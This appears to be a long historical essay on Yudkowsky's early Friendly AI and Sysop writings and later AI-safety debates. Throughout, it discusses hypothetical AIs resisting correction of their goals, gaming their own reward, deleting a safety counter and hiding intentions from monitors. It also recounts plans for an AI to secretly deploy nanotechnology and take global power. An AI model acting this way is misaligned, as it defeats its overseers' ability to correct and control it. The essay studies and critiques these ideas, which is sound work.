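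In the last stage, once Elisson looked promising, the team would secretly rent the best supercomputer it could get, perhaps for a few days at a total cost of a couple of million dollars. Using a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement, the AI would develop full molecular machinery within days. The machines would spread unnoticed until they could disable nuclear weapons and stop riots, and the public would learn what had happened only then. The AI would therefore create nanotechnology before anyone else rather than prevent it, and humanity's survival would depend on what the AI did with it.

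Unlike Good, Yudkowsky made contingency plans. If nanotechnology came first, he wanted survival stations in space, with enough people to keep the species going. Programmers could also design a cruder seed AI in advance and run it on the far more powerful computers nanotechnology would make possible. In case of a nuclear war, he suggested storing AI research where survivors might find it, perhaps in Australia. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he marked much of the document as obsolete. A private team would now write the seed AI, and the open-source industry became the fallback.

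### A shared fate and the belief in ethical machines

The *Principles* set out this small group's obligations to everyone else. The principle of Activism required them to act on their belief in the Singularity. Yudkowsky gave a rating of 25% to a person who helped when an opportunity arose, 50% to one who looked for opportunities, and 80% to one who planned and created them. Another principle, Ultratechnology, ruled out reaching the Singularity by mystical means.

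Globalism ruled out a private Singularity. Yudkowsky argued that someone who wanted to be the first upload and leave everybody else behind was not a Singularitarian, just as someone who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian and could just as well support a dictatorship. Members could believe that the first group to develop AI would control the universe, but only if they were willing to let another Singularitarian get there first. They could even believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity, provided they expected to die too. Everyone had to share the same fate, even a bad one, but most people had no part in choosing it.

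The hoped-for fate was Apotheosis, which meant endless growth in mind and character for every human being, without death. Yudkowsky stressed that this could never be promised. He wrote that even if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would exterminate them, creating one might still be a goal that all humanity could share, because dying for something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanowar.

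He could accept this partly because of his view of intelligence. In the revised text of 2001 he admitted that he had once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and that such ethics would look like kindness and love. This belief assumes first that a mind far more intelligent than people would find out what is right and do it, and second that what is right would also be good for people. In 2001 he still thought the first assumption "probably true" but called the second unknown. A superintelligence might break people up for spare atoms and be right to do so, in which case people who fully understood the matter would agree.

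Bostrom had already challenged the first part in 1998, using his park-bench example to argue that a mind can know everything people believe about right and wrong without wanting to act on it. If Bostrom was right, the builders could not leave ethics to the machine, and the danger depended partly on their own competence. The institute proposed Friendly AI to address this problem.

### Would haste make the Singularity safer?

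Gordon Worley, who edited the *Singularitarian FAQ*, saw a way to pursue the Singularity both quickly and safely. He thought there was a high chance of disaster if anyone launched one immediately, because nobody had experience writing a general intelligence, let alone a Friendly one. But he argued that research towards the Singularity "both brings it closer and makes it safer", so the danger would fall as the Singularity approached. He also warned that this was no reason for delay, since an early Singularity would save millions of lives.

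Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day comes to about 55 million a year, which is a serious reason not to delay. But with six billion people alive, a year's delay would, on average, save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk of killing everyone by about one percentage point.

Worley's claim holds if the people who make AI more capable also do the safety work, and if nobody can use the more capable AI without the safety work. An open-source plan makes that unlikely. One of Yudkowsky's own rules of navigation was to assume that at least one person in any large group will do what you are worried about. By that rule, somebody would take the free code, leave out the precautions and run it.

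The case for haste depends on how likely a nanowar is and on whether every superintelligence would be benign. Suppose a hurried project has a 30% chance of producing a safe AI, and a careful one has a 60% chance but takes ten years longer. If the chance of a fatal nanowar in those ten years is *d*, the careful project succeeds with a probability of 0.6 × (1 − *d*), so haste is the better choice only if *d* is above one half. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology within about ten years and thought it would inevitably lead to war, so for him *d* was high. If every superintelligence is benign, care doesn't make a safe AI more likely, and even a tiny *d* is a reason to hurry. Someone who doubts both that nanowar is imminent and that every superintelligence would be benign has little reason to rush.

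Eugen Leitl pressed the second doubt on the Extropians list in June 2002. He argued that a runaway seed AI would by default destroy life on Earth as a side effect, and said he trusted no human being to build one. Yudkowsky answered that, with the computing power of the time, anyone clever enough to build a seed AI would not by default get it wrong. In this reply he no longer relied on the machine's natural goodness, but he assumed that skill at making a mind intelligent brings skill at making it safe, and offered little evidence that it does.

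Yudkowsky's reply on delay was stronger. He wrote that an attempt to slow AI down would hold back universities before companies, companies before armies, and democracies before rogue states. He demanded a specific alternative, and Leitl admitted that he had none. This left the Singularitarians with the only worked-out plan in the argument, though it did not make the seed AI any safer. Yudkowsky later came to oppose rushing to build AI.

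### What became of the race

The years 2005 and 2010 passed with neither a seed AI nor a nanowar. As of December 2026, nobody has built the self-copying desktop factory that Drexler described, so the weapon behind the deadline does not exist. The last date in the *FAQ*, 2030, has not yet passed. Worley reported that most Singularitarians would take the lack of a Singularity by then as a sign that some disaster had prevented it.

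AI is now far ahead of molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky wanted AI to come first, but he expected that this would take a special effort. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that by June 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the model Claude, was warning that AI might soon begin to improve itself. In 1999 the threat was nanotechnology and the proposed remedy was AI, so a fast AI project could at least claim to be escaping the dangers of a different technology, whereas a company that hurries today is mostly racing other AI developers.

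The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, made this complaint about Anthropic in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, released on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories object that Anthropic is racing to be first with self-improving AI while warning that people might lose control of it, or that a few might use it to gain too much power. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, of dropping in February its commitments to pause unilaterally, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

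Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. One was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation Yudkowsky had proposed in his plan for getting there first. Another was Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI as fast as possible, so not every signatory can have been objecting to speed.

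Anthropic holds that it matters who builds AI and how carefully. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the stock-market debut that AI would go very differently if people were "obsessed with safety" than if they paid it little attention, and that this obsession had been part of the company from the start. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, the company had said that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry and that it had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

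Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His remarks support Anthropic's claim to candour, but they weaken any argument that an AI will be safe because careful people built it first. The company can reply that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on. In June it had asked AI laboratories, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their own successors.

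## Creating Friendly AI and the problem of a sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky's 1999 plan left open what the superhuman mind would want. In September 2000 he interrupted a longer work on AI design to write a "small subpaper" on the question. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced on 18 April that the subpaper had taken eight months and was now more than twice as long as the rest of the work. The Singularity Institute published the finished version that June.

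Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, ruled out any safeguard that depended on the AI being slow-witted or believing something false, because a self-improving AI would outgrow both conditions. Like Vinge, he assumed that nobody could confine it. The AI would therefore have to want the right things, and go on wanting them while it rewrote every part of itself. He based his working definition of the right things on individual wishes, so the AI should prevent involuntary pain, death and coercion, and try to do what people ask. But programmers make mistakes, so they also needed to be able to change its goals. These requirements conflict, because a mind that holds firmly to its goals will resist having them corrected.

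Yudkowsky designed for the worst case. When planning a toll bridge, a cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, most of it heavy lorries. Like the engineer, Yudkowsky assumed a takeoff within weeks or hours, an AI with its own nanotechnology, and programmers who had made fundamental philosophical errors. He also thought a hard takeoff was the most likely case. Goertzel expected AI to improve slowly within a human economy, and in October 2000 Yudkowsky hoped either to change Goertzel's mind or to persuade him that designing for the fast case made sense anyway. A bridge built for tanks will also carry a minivan, but the analogy holds only if a design for a hard takeoff also works for a slower kind of AI.

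### Goals that the AI treats as guesses

Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When he tries to correct its goals, it refuses because changing them would mean fewer copies. He then patches the AI so that its highest goal is for him to be satisfied with its goals, and it proposes to rewire his brain so that he will be satisfied with anything.

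An AI can refuse to let its programmers change its goals without feeling resentment or having a will to power. Suppose it has three goals and they want to delete one. If it lets them, its future self will pursue only two of the goals it has now. Stopping them keeps all three, which is better by its present standards, so it stops them.

His remedy, which he called "external reference semantics", was to have the AI treat its goals as a description of something outside itself that it might have got wrong, as a person might mistake the colour of a distant house. The AI would then treat what the programmers type as evidence. In his example, the AI is 90% sure that an action is Friendly. It expects the programmers to approve 80% of Friendly actions and object to one in 10,000. It expects them to object to 90% of unFriendly actions and approve 1% by mistake. In 100,000 such cases, they would object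 9,009 times, and the action would be unFriendly in 9,000 of these. A single objection therefore takes the AI from 90% confidence that the action is Friendly to 99.9% confidence that it is not. Because programmers are more likely to comment on unFriendly actions, hearing nothing raises the AI's confidence that the action is Friendly from 90% to about 95%.

An AI that recognizes its description of Friendliness may be wrong has its own reason to let people correct it. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. To improve those odds, the AI should keep listening to people who may be able to correct the description.

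The AI trusts its programmers because they told it to. If it later read about human nature and put the chance that they were deluding themselves at 0.2%, nothing they typed could raise its confidence in their claims above 99.8%. A deliberate lie about something basic could discredit nearly everything they had taught it. Yudkowsky therefore warned programmers against even exaggerating their confidence.

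The rest of the design also had to be in place before the AI reached what he called the "Bayesian Boundary". At that point it would understand people well enough to predict anything its programmers might say, so their actual words would give it no new information. He expected it to keep obeying the instructions they would have given for good reasons, but they would lose their power to correct it just as it became most powerful.

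### The reasons behind a goal

An AI that is given only instructions cannot tell when they rest on a mistake. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two groups fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters favour the right and the Sinisters the left, but both want fewer accidents. If Dexter programmers simply tell a traffic AI to keep cars on the right, it adopts their position. If it also learns that they chose the right to reduce accidents, it can check the accident figures and switch to the left if that is safer.

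He called the considerations behind a goal "shapers". Some are explicit principles, while others are habits of thought that people rarely put into words. For example, if someone proposes that an AI should give half as much weight to requests from people with certain surnames, most listeners will immediately ask why, because they expect any difference in treatment to rest on a relevant difference between the people. When programmers feel that something is right but cannot say why, they can mark it as an "anchor" to signal to the AI that there is a reason to look for.

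Yudkowsky wanted the AI's final goals not to depend on who built it. Two teams with different philosophies should end up with AIs that agree more closely than the teams do, because people who must keep justifying themselves tend to fall back on reasons everyone accepts. He expected the AI to base its goals on what humans have in common. If it added everyone's wishes together, the selfish ones would largely cancel out, since each favours a different person, while the altruistic ones would reinforce one another.

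This proposal was fairer than the one in *The Plan to Singularity*, where Yudkowsky's first answer to who should program the final AI was himself. But while selfish wishes may cancel out, most people's dislike of the same small minority would not, and he was willing to settle some disagreements by majority vote. He also had little evidence about how much morality people share. When a reader asked for some in June 2002, he cited an argument from evolutionary psychology that complex inherited traits almost always belong to a whole species. The argument makes a shared moral psychology plausible, but doesn't show that such a psychology would lead everyone to the same conclusions.

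### An AI that can see its own design as a mistake

The programmers might also give the AI the wrong kind of goal system. To deal with this, Yudkowsky proposed "causal validity semantics", in which the AI would regard its own design as the result of an intention that might have gone wrong. Suppose an AI sets out to type "friendly" and finds "frq" on the screen. It deletes the "q" because the letter did not come from its plan. In the same way, a programmer's bug does not come from the programmer's intention. An AI that understood this could correct its goals, its code, and even the theory on which its programmers had based them.

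With this addition, the AI that wanted to copy its programmer accepts his correction, because it knows that its goals should come from what a sane programmer would want. But it has already transformed the Midwest during the conversation. Yudkowsky therefore added a habit of checking first, since a ten-second delay does much less harm than obliterating the Midwest by mistake.

In 2002 Yudkowsky wrote an imaginary conversation in which a programmer teaches this attitude to an AI named Aileen. The programmer explains that when an AI's makers react to its plans with horror, they have probably built it wrongly. There are exceptions, such as selfish programmers who might be horrified that their AI had become altruistic and would not make them kings of the world, but who would come to agree with it if they became more intelligent. Aileen objects that if its foundations were wrong, they would override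 this lesson and it would still think itself right. The programmer answers that an AI that gives in to mistaken programmers can usually correct the error later, but one that defies programmers who are right usually cannot, and Aileen accepts this.

Yudkowsky wrote both parts, so Aileen's agreement is no evidence that a real AI would agree. Still, he tentatively called the design "structurally inescapable", meaning that an AI built this way should be able to recognise any error he could imagine. When the same reader asked what knowledge he still lacked, he replied that he had already fixed every gap he knew of.

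He had been more cautious in 2001, when he called his conclusions very tentative and admitted to a problem at the root of the design. The design relied on the rule that nothing can be more valid than its cause, which is why the stray "q" has to go. But tracing the causes back far enough leads to a time before life on Earth, when nothing was valid. His answer was to let the AI's considerations, taken together, judge each separate part, though he admitted he was "slightly shaky" about some of this. This approach also requires the AI to have a roughly correct idea of what its programmers really intended before it can identify their mistakes, and if that idea is wrong, the AI will use it to judge everything else.

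### Eurisko and "Singularity-safing"

An AI might take off before its programmers had finished making it Friendly. Yudkowsky pointed out that when a takeoff becomes possible depends on the AI's computing power and its ability to rewrite its own code, not on how much its programmers have taught it about Friendliness. The longer AI took to arrive, the faster computers would be, so even a fairly crude program might take off, and do so more quickly. This counts against Gordon Worley's hope that research would make the Singularity safer while bringing it closer, unless researchers kept progress on Friendliness in step with progress on AI.

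Yudkowsky's example was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that Yudkowsky had used as a model for his own seed AI. Eurisko could invent and improve its own rules of thumb, and one rule learned to cheat by assigning itself a high value. Yudkowsky argued that when Lenat first switched Eurisko on, there was a tiny chance of a hard takeoff, because nobody had ever run a system of that kind. The only safeguard was that a takeoff happened to be impossible. If one had occurred, nothing in the program would have guided what followed.

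Yudkowsky contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They allegedly put the chance at three in a million, and Emil Konopinski and two colleagues wrote a paper to show that it could not happen. With about 2.3 billion people alive in the mid-1940s, those odds amount to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, enough to justify a paper. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had asked the same question about Eurisko. But Lenat could not have calculated his risk as the physicists did, because there was no theory of intelligence comparable to their equations.

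Yudkowsky called a system "Singularity-safed" if a hard takeoff that started at once would not mean automatic catastrophe. He described three kinds:

- A mature AI has the complete goal architecture and has learned enough about Friendliness to work out the rest by itself.
- A young AI has an ethical rule that tells it to slow down and ask for directions if a takeoff begins.
- A self-improving program of any kind, however primitive, contains ordinary code that saves its state and halts it if its improvement suddenly speeds up.

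The last two rely on a controlled ascent, a deliberate pause that lets the programmers catch up. They still have to finish making the AI Friendly, but the pause gives them time to do it.

### The improvements counter

Yudkowsky thought a simple counter could trigger the pause in a primitive program similar to Eurisko. Each new or better rule, successful adjustment or discovery would count as one improvement, and a normal day might bring 1,000. From time to time, a programmer would check the system and press a switch to validate everything it had done up to half an hour earlier. He suggested three limits for an AI of middling ability.

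| Unvalidated improvements | What happens | What brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | The AI stops improving itself and calls the programmers | One of the AI's own goals |
| 51,000 | The AI saves its state and shuts down | One of the AI's own goals |
| 51,050 | An emergency shutdown | Ordinary code, whatever the AI's goals |

If the system makes 1,000 improvements a day and the programmers validate them every evening, the number of unvalidated improvements never comes near the limits. If the programmers all go on holiday for two weeks, it reaches 14,000. An optional early warning would go off at 10,000, on the tenth day, but the system would keep running. It would stop improving itself only after fifty days without validation.

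At 10,000 improvements an hour, the warning comes after one hour and the AI stops after five. A burst that begins at ten in the evening would end at three in the morning, with nobody in the building. If the AI failed to stop and kept the same pace, it would shut itself down six minutes later, and the emergency code would act 18 seconds after that. Programmers who are present and see nothing wrong can press the validation switch to let the AI continue. Each press leaves the last half-hour's 5,000 improvements on the counter, so they need to press it at least every four and a half hours.

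Yudkowsky wanted the program to check the counter after every improvement, because a fast machine might change a great deal in an hour. At a million improvements an hour, it would reach the first limit in three minutes, and an hourly check would come 950,000 improvements too late. The check takes almost no resources, and he recommended it for every self-improving system, whether or not its makers were aiming at general intelligence. Even without a takeoff, programmers who leave a program running overnight should still be able to recognise it in the morning.

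He called the counter a makeshift safeguard. It measures how many improvements the AI makes but not how good they are, so a profound discovery counts the same as a trivial adjustment. An AI might reach general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements, before the counter stops it. It might also delete the counter, mistaking it for a bug. He claimed that the counter would provide 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort, but this was a rule of thumb that he had no measurements to support. The counter also depends on careful human review, because someone who approves 50,000 changes after a quick look resets it without learning much about the AI.

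### Why the AI would have to agree to the pause

An AI that could read its own code would notice that something had switched off its self-improvement. It would probably regard this as a fault to repair, because it had until then valued self-improvement as a way to become more Friendly. Yudkowsky concluded that, beyond a certain point, a safeguard works only if the AI's own goals give it a reason to cooperate.

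In his numerical illustration, each further step of growth is normally worth +1,000 to the AI. When growth gets too far ahead of human guidance, it becomes more likely to lead the AI astray, so the value of another step falls to −100, and the AI stops and calls for help. If growth somehow continues past the next limit, the value drops to −10,000 and the AI goes into stasis. The improvements it has already made keep their value, so it has no reason to undo them. The scheme requires the AI to believe that it might be wrong in ways it cannot detect alone.

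It also requires an AI that is not hiding anything. Yudkowsky considered a "flight recorder" that would store enough information to reconstruct every moment of the AI's thinking, so that people could later search for the moment it decided to conceal its intentions. A full check would need as much computing power as the AI had used in its whole existence, and he did not expect the institute to afford it. In a cheaper version, the AI would help build a system that wrote the AI's thoughts in readable form to a record the AI could not alter. This would work only if the decision to hide something appeared in the record before the hiding began.

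A short delay would make the AI's growth more likely to do good, but a permanent one would give up all the good that growth could do. Yudkowsky therefore thought that no properly reasoning goal system, Friendly or otherwise, could justify a permanent delay. The programmers could ask for repeated short delays, but these too would be unjustified if the AI decided that they were merely "an excuse for loss of nerve".

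The argument is reasonable if the AI is already trustworthy. If it has a hidden flaw, the programmers may keep asking for time because they sense something is wrong, and the AI may mistake their alarm for cowardice. Aileen's lesson about horrified programmers was supposed to prevent this, but Yudkowsky expected that lesson to stop applying once the AI was far enough above human level. The design also did not let humanity decide, after careful thought, against having a Singularity.

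Few people would know that a pause was under way. Unless society had become calmer about the Singularity, Yudkowsky wanted a project in a hard takeoff to call the institute's "Friendship Evangelist", a planned adviser to other AI projects, who should then tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky. He wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" throughout. If all went well, the AI would become the Transition Guide and decide what to do with its power.

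### The reception of the design and what became of it

The institute printed praise from two well-known readers at the front of the text. Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, though he disagreed with it about speed, and Drexler thought it had begun to fill a large gap in the picture of humanity's future. Marvin Minsky was less engaged. He had heard Yudkowsky speak on Friendly AI in 2000, and gave the example of an AI that wipes people out so that they cannot interfere with its work on the Goldbach Conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. In an email that October, Yudkowsky dismissed him as still stuck at an elementary stage. The 2001 text nevertheless uses a similar story about the Riemann hypothesis as a stock example and credits it to Minsky.

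The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2003) objected in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that Bayesian reasoning was not enough to produce intelligence and that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, was fundamental to it.

On this point, events favoured Hibbard. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that developers train on huge datasets and then adjust with feedback and rewards. Developers do not write these systems' goals as a list with a probability beside each one. Yudkowsky had put "self-opaque neural nets" among the easy cases because such an AI would lack the skill to rewrite its goals or resist changes to them. In the same table, he listed an AI whose thoughts its programmers cannot read as a hard case. Trained networks have turned out to fit both descriptions, since they cannot easily edit themselves and their developers cannot simply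 mark a goal inside them as uncertain. Nor can developers look up whether a model treats human approval as evidence of what is right or as the thing to aim for.

Yudkowsky was slow to change his mind about where intelligence comes from. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he still held that it came mostly from architecture and deep insights. If he had been right, programmers who understood the architecture might also have known where to put the goals.

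The improvements counter does not fit trained networks well either. One training run changes billions of numbers, and nothing in it obviously counts as a single improvement. A company could count training runs or limit the computing power they use, but it would then be regulating its own staff more than the AI. A hard takeoff has not happened so far. AI has taken years to reach its present level, and people have had time to study each generation of models, though this would be less reassuring if models began to design their own successors.

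Other parts of the text have lasted better. Yudkowsky warned that if certain signals can adjust an AI's goals, the AI may come to pursue the signals themselves, even if its programmers describe the goals as uncertain. The warning applies to a model that learns from people's ratings, since it may learn to please the raters instead of doing what they want. The idea of a controlled ascent has also returned. Anthropic proposed a similar pause in June 2026 when it asked AI laboratories to prepare for a coordinated slowdown, though with companies in place of the counter and no need for the AI's consent.

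In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) updated the institute's account of what a Friendly AI should aim for. By about 2011, a commenter in the forum thread *cfai doc in siai faq* was calling the 2001 text obsolete and largely replaced by the newer one. Another commenter said that Yudkowsky himself insisted it was obsolete, but that a few people at the institute still found important points in it that nobody had made elsewhere.

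By 2013, Yudkowsky no longer spoke as though he had fixed every gap he knew of. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him telling the grantmaker that he needed to describe "a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI" as quickly as possible. Thirteen years later, the problem was still open for the companies building the most capable systems, as Evan Hubinger showed when he admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet.

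## The Transition Guide and the Sysop Scenario

A takeoff that ended well, with or without a controlled ascent, would produce what Yudkowsky called the Transition Guide, a Friendly AI at or well above the transhuman level. It could change the world in ways no group of people could. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky described it as "humanity's emissary into an absolute unknown" and guessed what it would do when it arrived. He called this guess the Sysop Scenario, and members of the transhumanist mailing lists argued about it from 2000 to 2002.

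### Whether the Guide should take power

Yudkowsky expected that the Guide could gain great power almost at once. He thought an AI that understood how proteins fold could design molecular machines, order the parts from commercial laboratories that make DNA and turn it into protein, and have nanotechnology as soon as the parts arrived. By the early 2020s, DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most proteins, but nanotechnology did not follow, so predicting shapes alone was not enough. Yudkowsky thought the Guide would probably not need such tools. He expected the step from human to slightly transhuman intelligence to matter as much as the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*.

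The Guide would therefore have to decide how much of the future it should control, and whether to acquire that power at all. Yudkowsky thought it should acquire as much power as it could, as fast as it could. In his view, people fear power because humans evolved to abuse it, and a mind that did not evolve need not share that tendency. He made this conclusion conditional on the claim that power corrupts only humans, and he wanted the Guide to be able to reach a different conclusion.

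His argument removes only the worry that an AI would be corrupt. In his own story, an AI turned the Midwest into copies of its programmer because it had the wrong goal and enough power to pursue it, not because it was corrupt.

Yudkowsky wrote that the Guide had to be "complete, and independent" because nobody knew what lay beyond the Singularity, so its programmers could not prepare it for particular discoveries. It had to understand the philosophy behind its own creation well enough to find mistakes in it. He had never heard a good argument that pain and death were good, but many people believed they were, and he thought it would be inexcusable to build an AI that could not cope if they turned out to be right. The Guide would have to work out whether he was badly wrong, his opponents were, or each person should settle such questions alone, and nobody would be able to overrule it if it judged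 badly.

### A six-billionth of the Solar System

Yudkowsky took much of his picture from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most people in the novel are uploads who live in "polises", which Yudkowsky imagined as computers a few metres across that hold trillions of minds or more. A few biological humans remain on Earth. After a hard takeoff, he expected events to run in this order:

1. The Guide develops nanotechnology by the fastest possible route.
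2. It builds a Sysop or turns itself into one. "Sysop" is short for "system operator", and here it means a single superintelligence that acts as the operating system of the Solar System and blocks coercion.
3. The Sysop sweeps the Earth with microscopic machines.
4. It offers everyone alive a choice between staying on Earth and uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System. People can also stay for a while to think about it.

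The offer of uploading comes last, when the Sysop already controls the planet. People can turn it down, but nobody asks them whether they want a Sysop.

Yudkowsky did not say how much a share would weigh. Standard figures for the masses of the Sun and planets give the following answer for six billion people.

| | Without the Sun | With the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Total mass | 2.7 × 10²⁷ kg | 2.0 × 10³⁰ kg |
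| One person's share | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ kg | 3.3 × 10²⁰ kg |
| Comparable object | A ball of rock about 65 km across | Slightly more than Vesta, the second most massive asteroid |
| Number of shares that add up to the Earth | About 13 million | About 18,000 |

Most of a share would be hydrogen and helium, since Jupiter and Saturn consist largely of these elements and hold more than nine-tenths of the planets' mass.

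Some people feared that only the rich could afford the Singularity. Yudkowsky replied that this could happen only if the Singularity were slow, because a Friendly superintelligence with nanotechnology would not care how much money anyone had. Dividing the Solar System equally raised a different problem, since uploads can copy themselves. If the Sysop divided it again whenever a new person appeared, someone who doubled 33 times would have more than eight billion copies, which together would own over half of it.

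He suggested dividing the mass once, among the people alive at the time, and tracking ownership afterwards. Anyone who created a new person would have to give that person a minimum amount of matter and computing power, perhaps enough to think at full speed until the end of the universe. If the minimum were one kilogram (an invented figure), a person with 4.4 × 10¹⁷ kg whose copies doubled in number every second would run out in under a minute, but everyone else would still have a full share.

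Yudkowsky used the term "pedestrians", which he credited to the pseudonymous "Debbie the Roboteer", for the people who stayed behind, choosing to remain human and keep to twentieth-century technology when they could have something better. He compared them to people on foot, who are slow and get wet in the rain but have rights, so drivers can't run them over. He thought it would be fair to leave them the Earth if they made up at least as large a fraction of humanity as the Earth does of the Solar System's mass. Excluding the Sun's mass, that means about 13 million people, but if the Sun is included, the population of a small town would be enough.

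The pedestrians would still have a Sysop. Yudkowsky expected it to keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth, so that nobody could take over the other inhabitants or create an AI on a home computer to torment it.

### The deck of cards and the hell polis

*Diaspora* does not explain why free, rich and immortal people should all live in peace, and Yudkowsky doubted that they would. Suppose every new seed AI founds its own polis with its own rules. Most of these AIs are good, and a few mistreat the people in their polises but leave outsiders alone. Sooner or later one is an aggressor, and it swallows everyone not already protected by another superintelligence. Yudkowsky compared this to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up.

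If, for illustration, each AI has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor is about 63% among 100 AIs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and over 99% among 500. This assumes that the AIs go wrong independently and that the earlier ones let the later ones start. If every team copied the same design, all 100 might be good or bad together. If the first good AIs cooperated to stop aggressors, they would collectively act as a Sysop.

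Perfect defences would not solve the problem, because they would also stop outsiders from rescuing the victims of a "hell polis", whose rulers create and torture trillions of people. Under a Sysop, communities might still have their own virtual operating systems, but these would all run on the Sysop, which would step in if anyone used one to abuse another mind.

A bad Sysop, however, would itself be a hell polis with nobody outside it, and the scenario has no fallback if that happens. Suppose, again with invented odds, that six billion people live in 100 sealed polises of equal size, and each polis has a 1% chance of being a hell. On average, 60 million people will live in a hell. If a single Sysop has the same 1% chance of being bad, all six billion people are at risk, and the average is also 60 million. The Sysop is therefore the better choice only if attackers can break through a polis's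 defences, or if its makers can get its risk below that of a typical polis.

Yudkowsky had given his own odds in March 2000. He was replying to a list member called sayke, who preferred to escape to Alpha Centauri or rely on mutually assured destruction. Yudkowsky argued that nobody can run away from a superintelligence and that deterrence would not work between superintelligences. He estimated that if a thousand people each tried to become a superintelligence and fought each other, each would have a 0.1% chance of winning, whereas a trusted Sysop had perhaps a 30% chance of working. That is 300 times better for each person, but it leaves a 70% chance of failure. The 0.1% also assumes that exactly one person survives the fight, and he gave no calculation for the 30%.

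### A prediction or a plan

In that message the Sysop was something for people to create, and in September 2000 Yudkowsky was still writing about "building a Sysop". *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) instead presents the Sysop as his personal expectation of what a Friendly AI would choose, and says that the AI's programmers do not get to decide. A Friendly AI would favour many independent civilisations if no single entity could in fact be trusted with power, or if the frustration of people who hate Sysops outweighed the suffering in hell polises.

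In December 2001 Yudkowsky gave the Sysop Scenario the modest purpose of showing that war between transhumans had at least one conceivable solution, so that nobody could call the problem unsolvable. Michael Roy Ames (2002), in *Re:fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, agreed that Friendly AI was a design and the Sysop only one of many speculations. He thought readers confused the two because Yudkowsky had discussed them side by side.

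Eugen Leitl, the most persistent critic on the Extropians list, replied that people who build an entity to make such a decision have made a decision themselves. Yudkowsky answered that the builders would not exert undue influence on the outcome. But he also said that the team had to build an AI able to serve as the sole overseer if necessary. Outsiders therefore had good reason to object in advance, since they would have no veto once such an AI existed.

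### Distrust of a single power

Robert Bradbury, another member of the list, complained that under a Sysop people could develop only as fast as their "overlord(s)" allowed. Yudkowsky thought Bradbury was picturing the Sysop as a tribal chief because humans had never met any other kind of mind. He argued that a Sysop with no wish to meddle would be as impartial as the laws of physics. In his example, people could use their own matter however they liked, but anyone who started turning it into a laser to fire at a neighbour's home would get an "illegal operation" error.

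Yudkowsky had a "Standing Challenge" for critics to find a specific action that people ought to be free to take but that a Sysop would forbid. Jim Fehlinger took it up in March 2001. He asked whether people could leave for a universe of their own, whether alone, with a friend or all together. He was nervous because the Sysop would have to keep improving itself, perhaps forever, to out-think any group of its clients. Over that much time it might change in a way nobody had foreseen.

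Yudkowsky replied that the Sysop would be a Friendly superintelligence that had chosen the role, and that it would give up the role if the arrangement failed. People could then leave, though torture might return to the universe. This reply covers only cases where a catastrophe has already broken the system. In ordinary times, a group that leaves for good could become the sealed society that the hell-polis argument is meant to prevent, so Fehlinger had found an answer to the challenge. If the Sysop's own judgement had failed, it might not notice that it should step down.

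In August 2001 Anders Sandberg objected that the Sysop, like an enlightened despot, could not rule well without accurate knowledge of what everybody wants. An AI that kept track of this would have to process about as much information as the whole of society. The AI would have to grow as society became more complex, so it would either limit growth or leave society spending most of its resources on monitoring itself. Sandberg also expected some threats to be undecidable, meaning that no finite computation could show whether they were dangerous. He preferred a society that keeps changing, suffers disasters and develops countermeasures, though he admitted that this was messy and hard to analyse.

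Brian Atkins, of the Singularity Institute, compared the Sysop to the United States Constitution, which rules out certain things without limiting what develops on top of it. He thought the Sysop would need to be only as intelligent as the most complex being under its protection, and could simulate anything new to learn its effects. Fehlinger's worry about conspiracies suggests that this much intelligence might not be enough, because a thousand beings might combine against an overseer that could match any one of them. Simulation does not fully answer Sandberg either, since something that does no harm in a year of simulation may do some in the second. But a Sysop that could block a harmful act as it began would not always need to predict it. Atkins made a stronger case against the alternative, writing that humanity's survival of nuclear weapons so far did not mean it would survive once six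 billion individuals had far greater powers.

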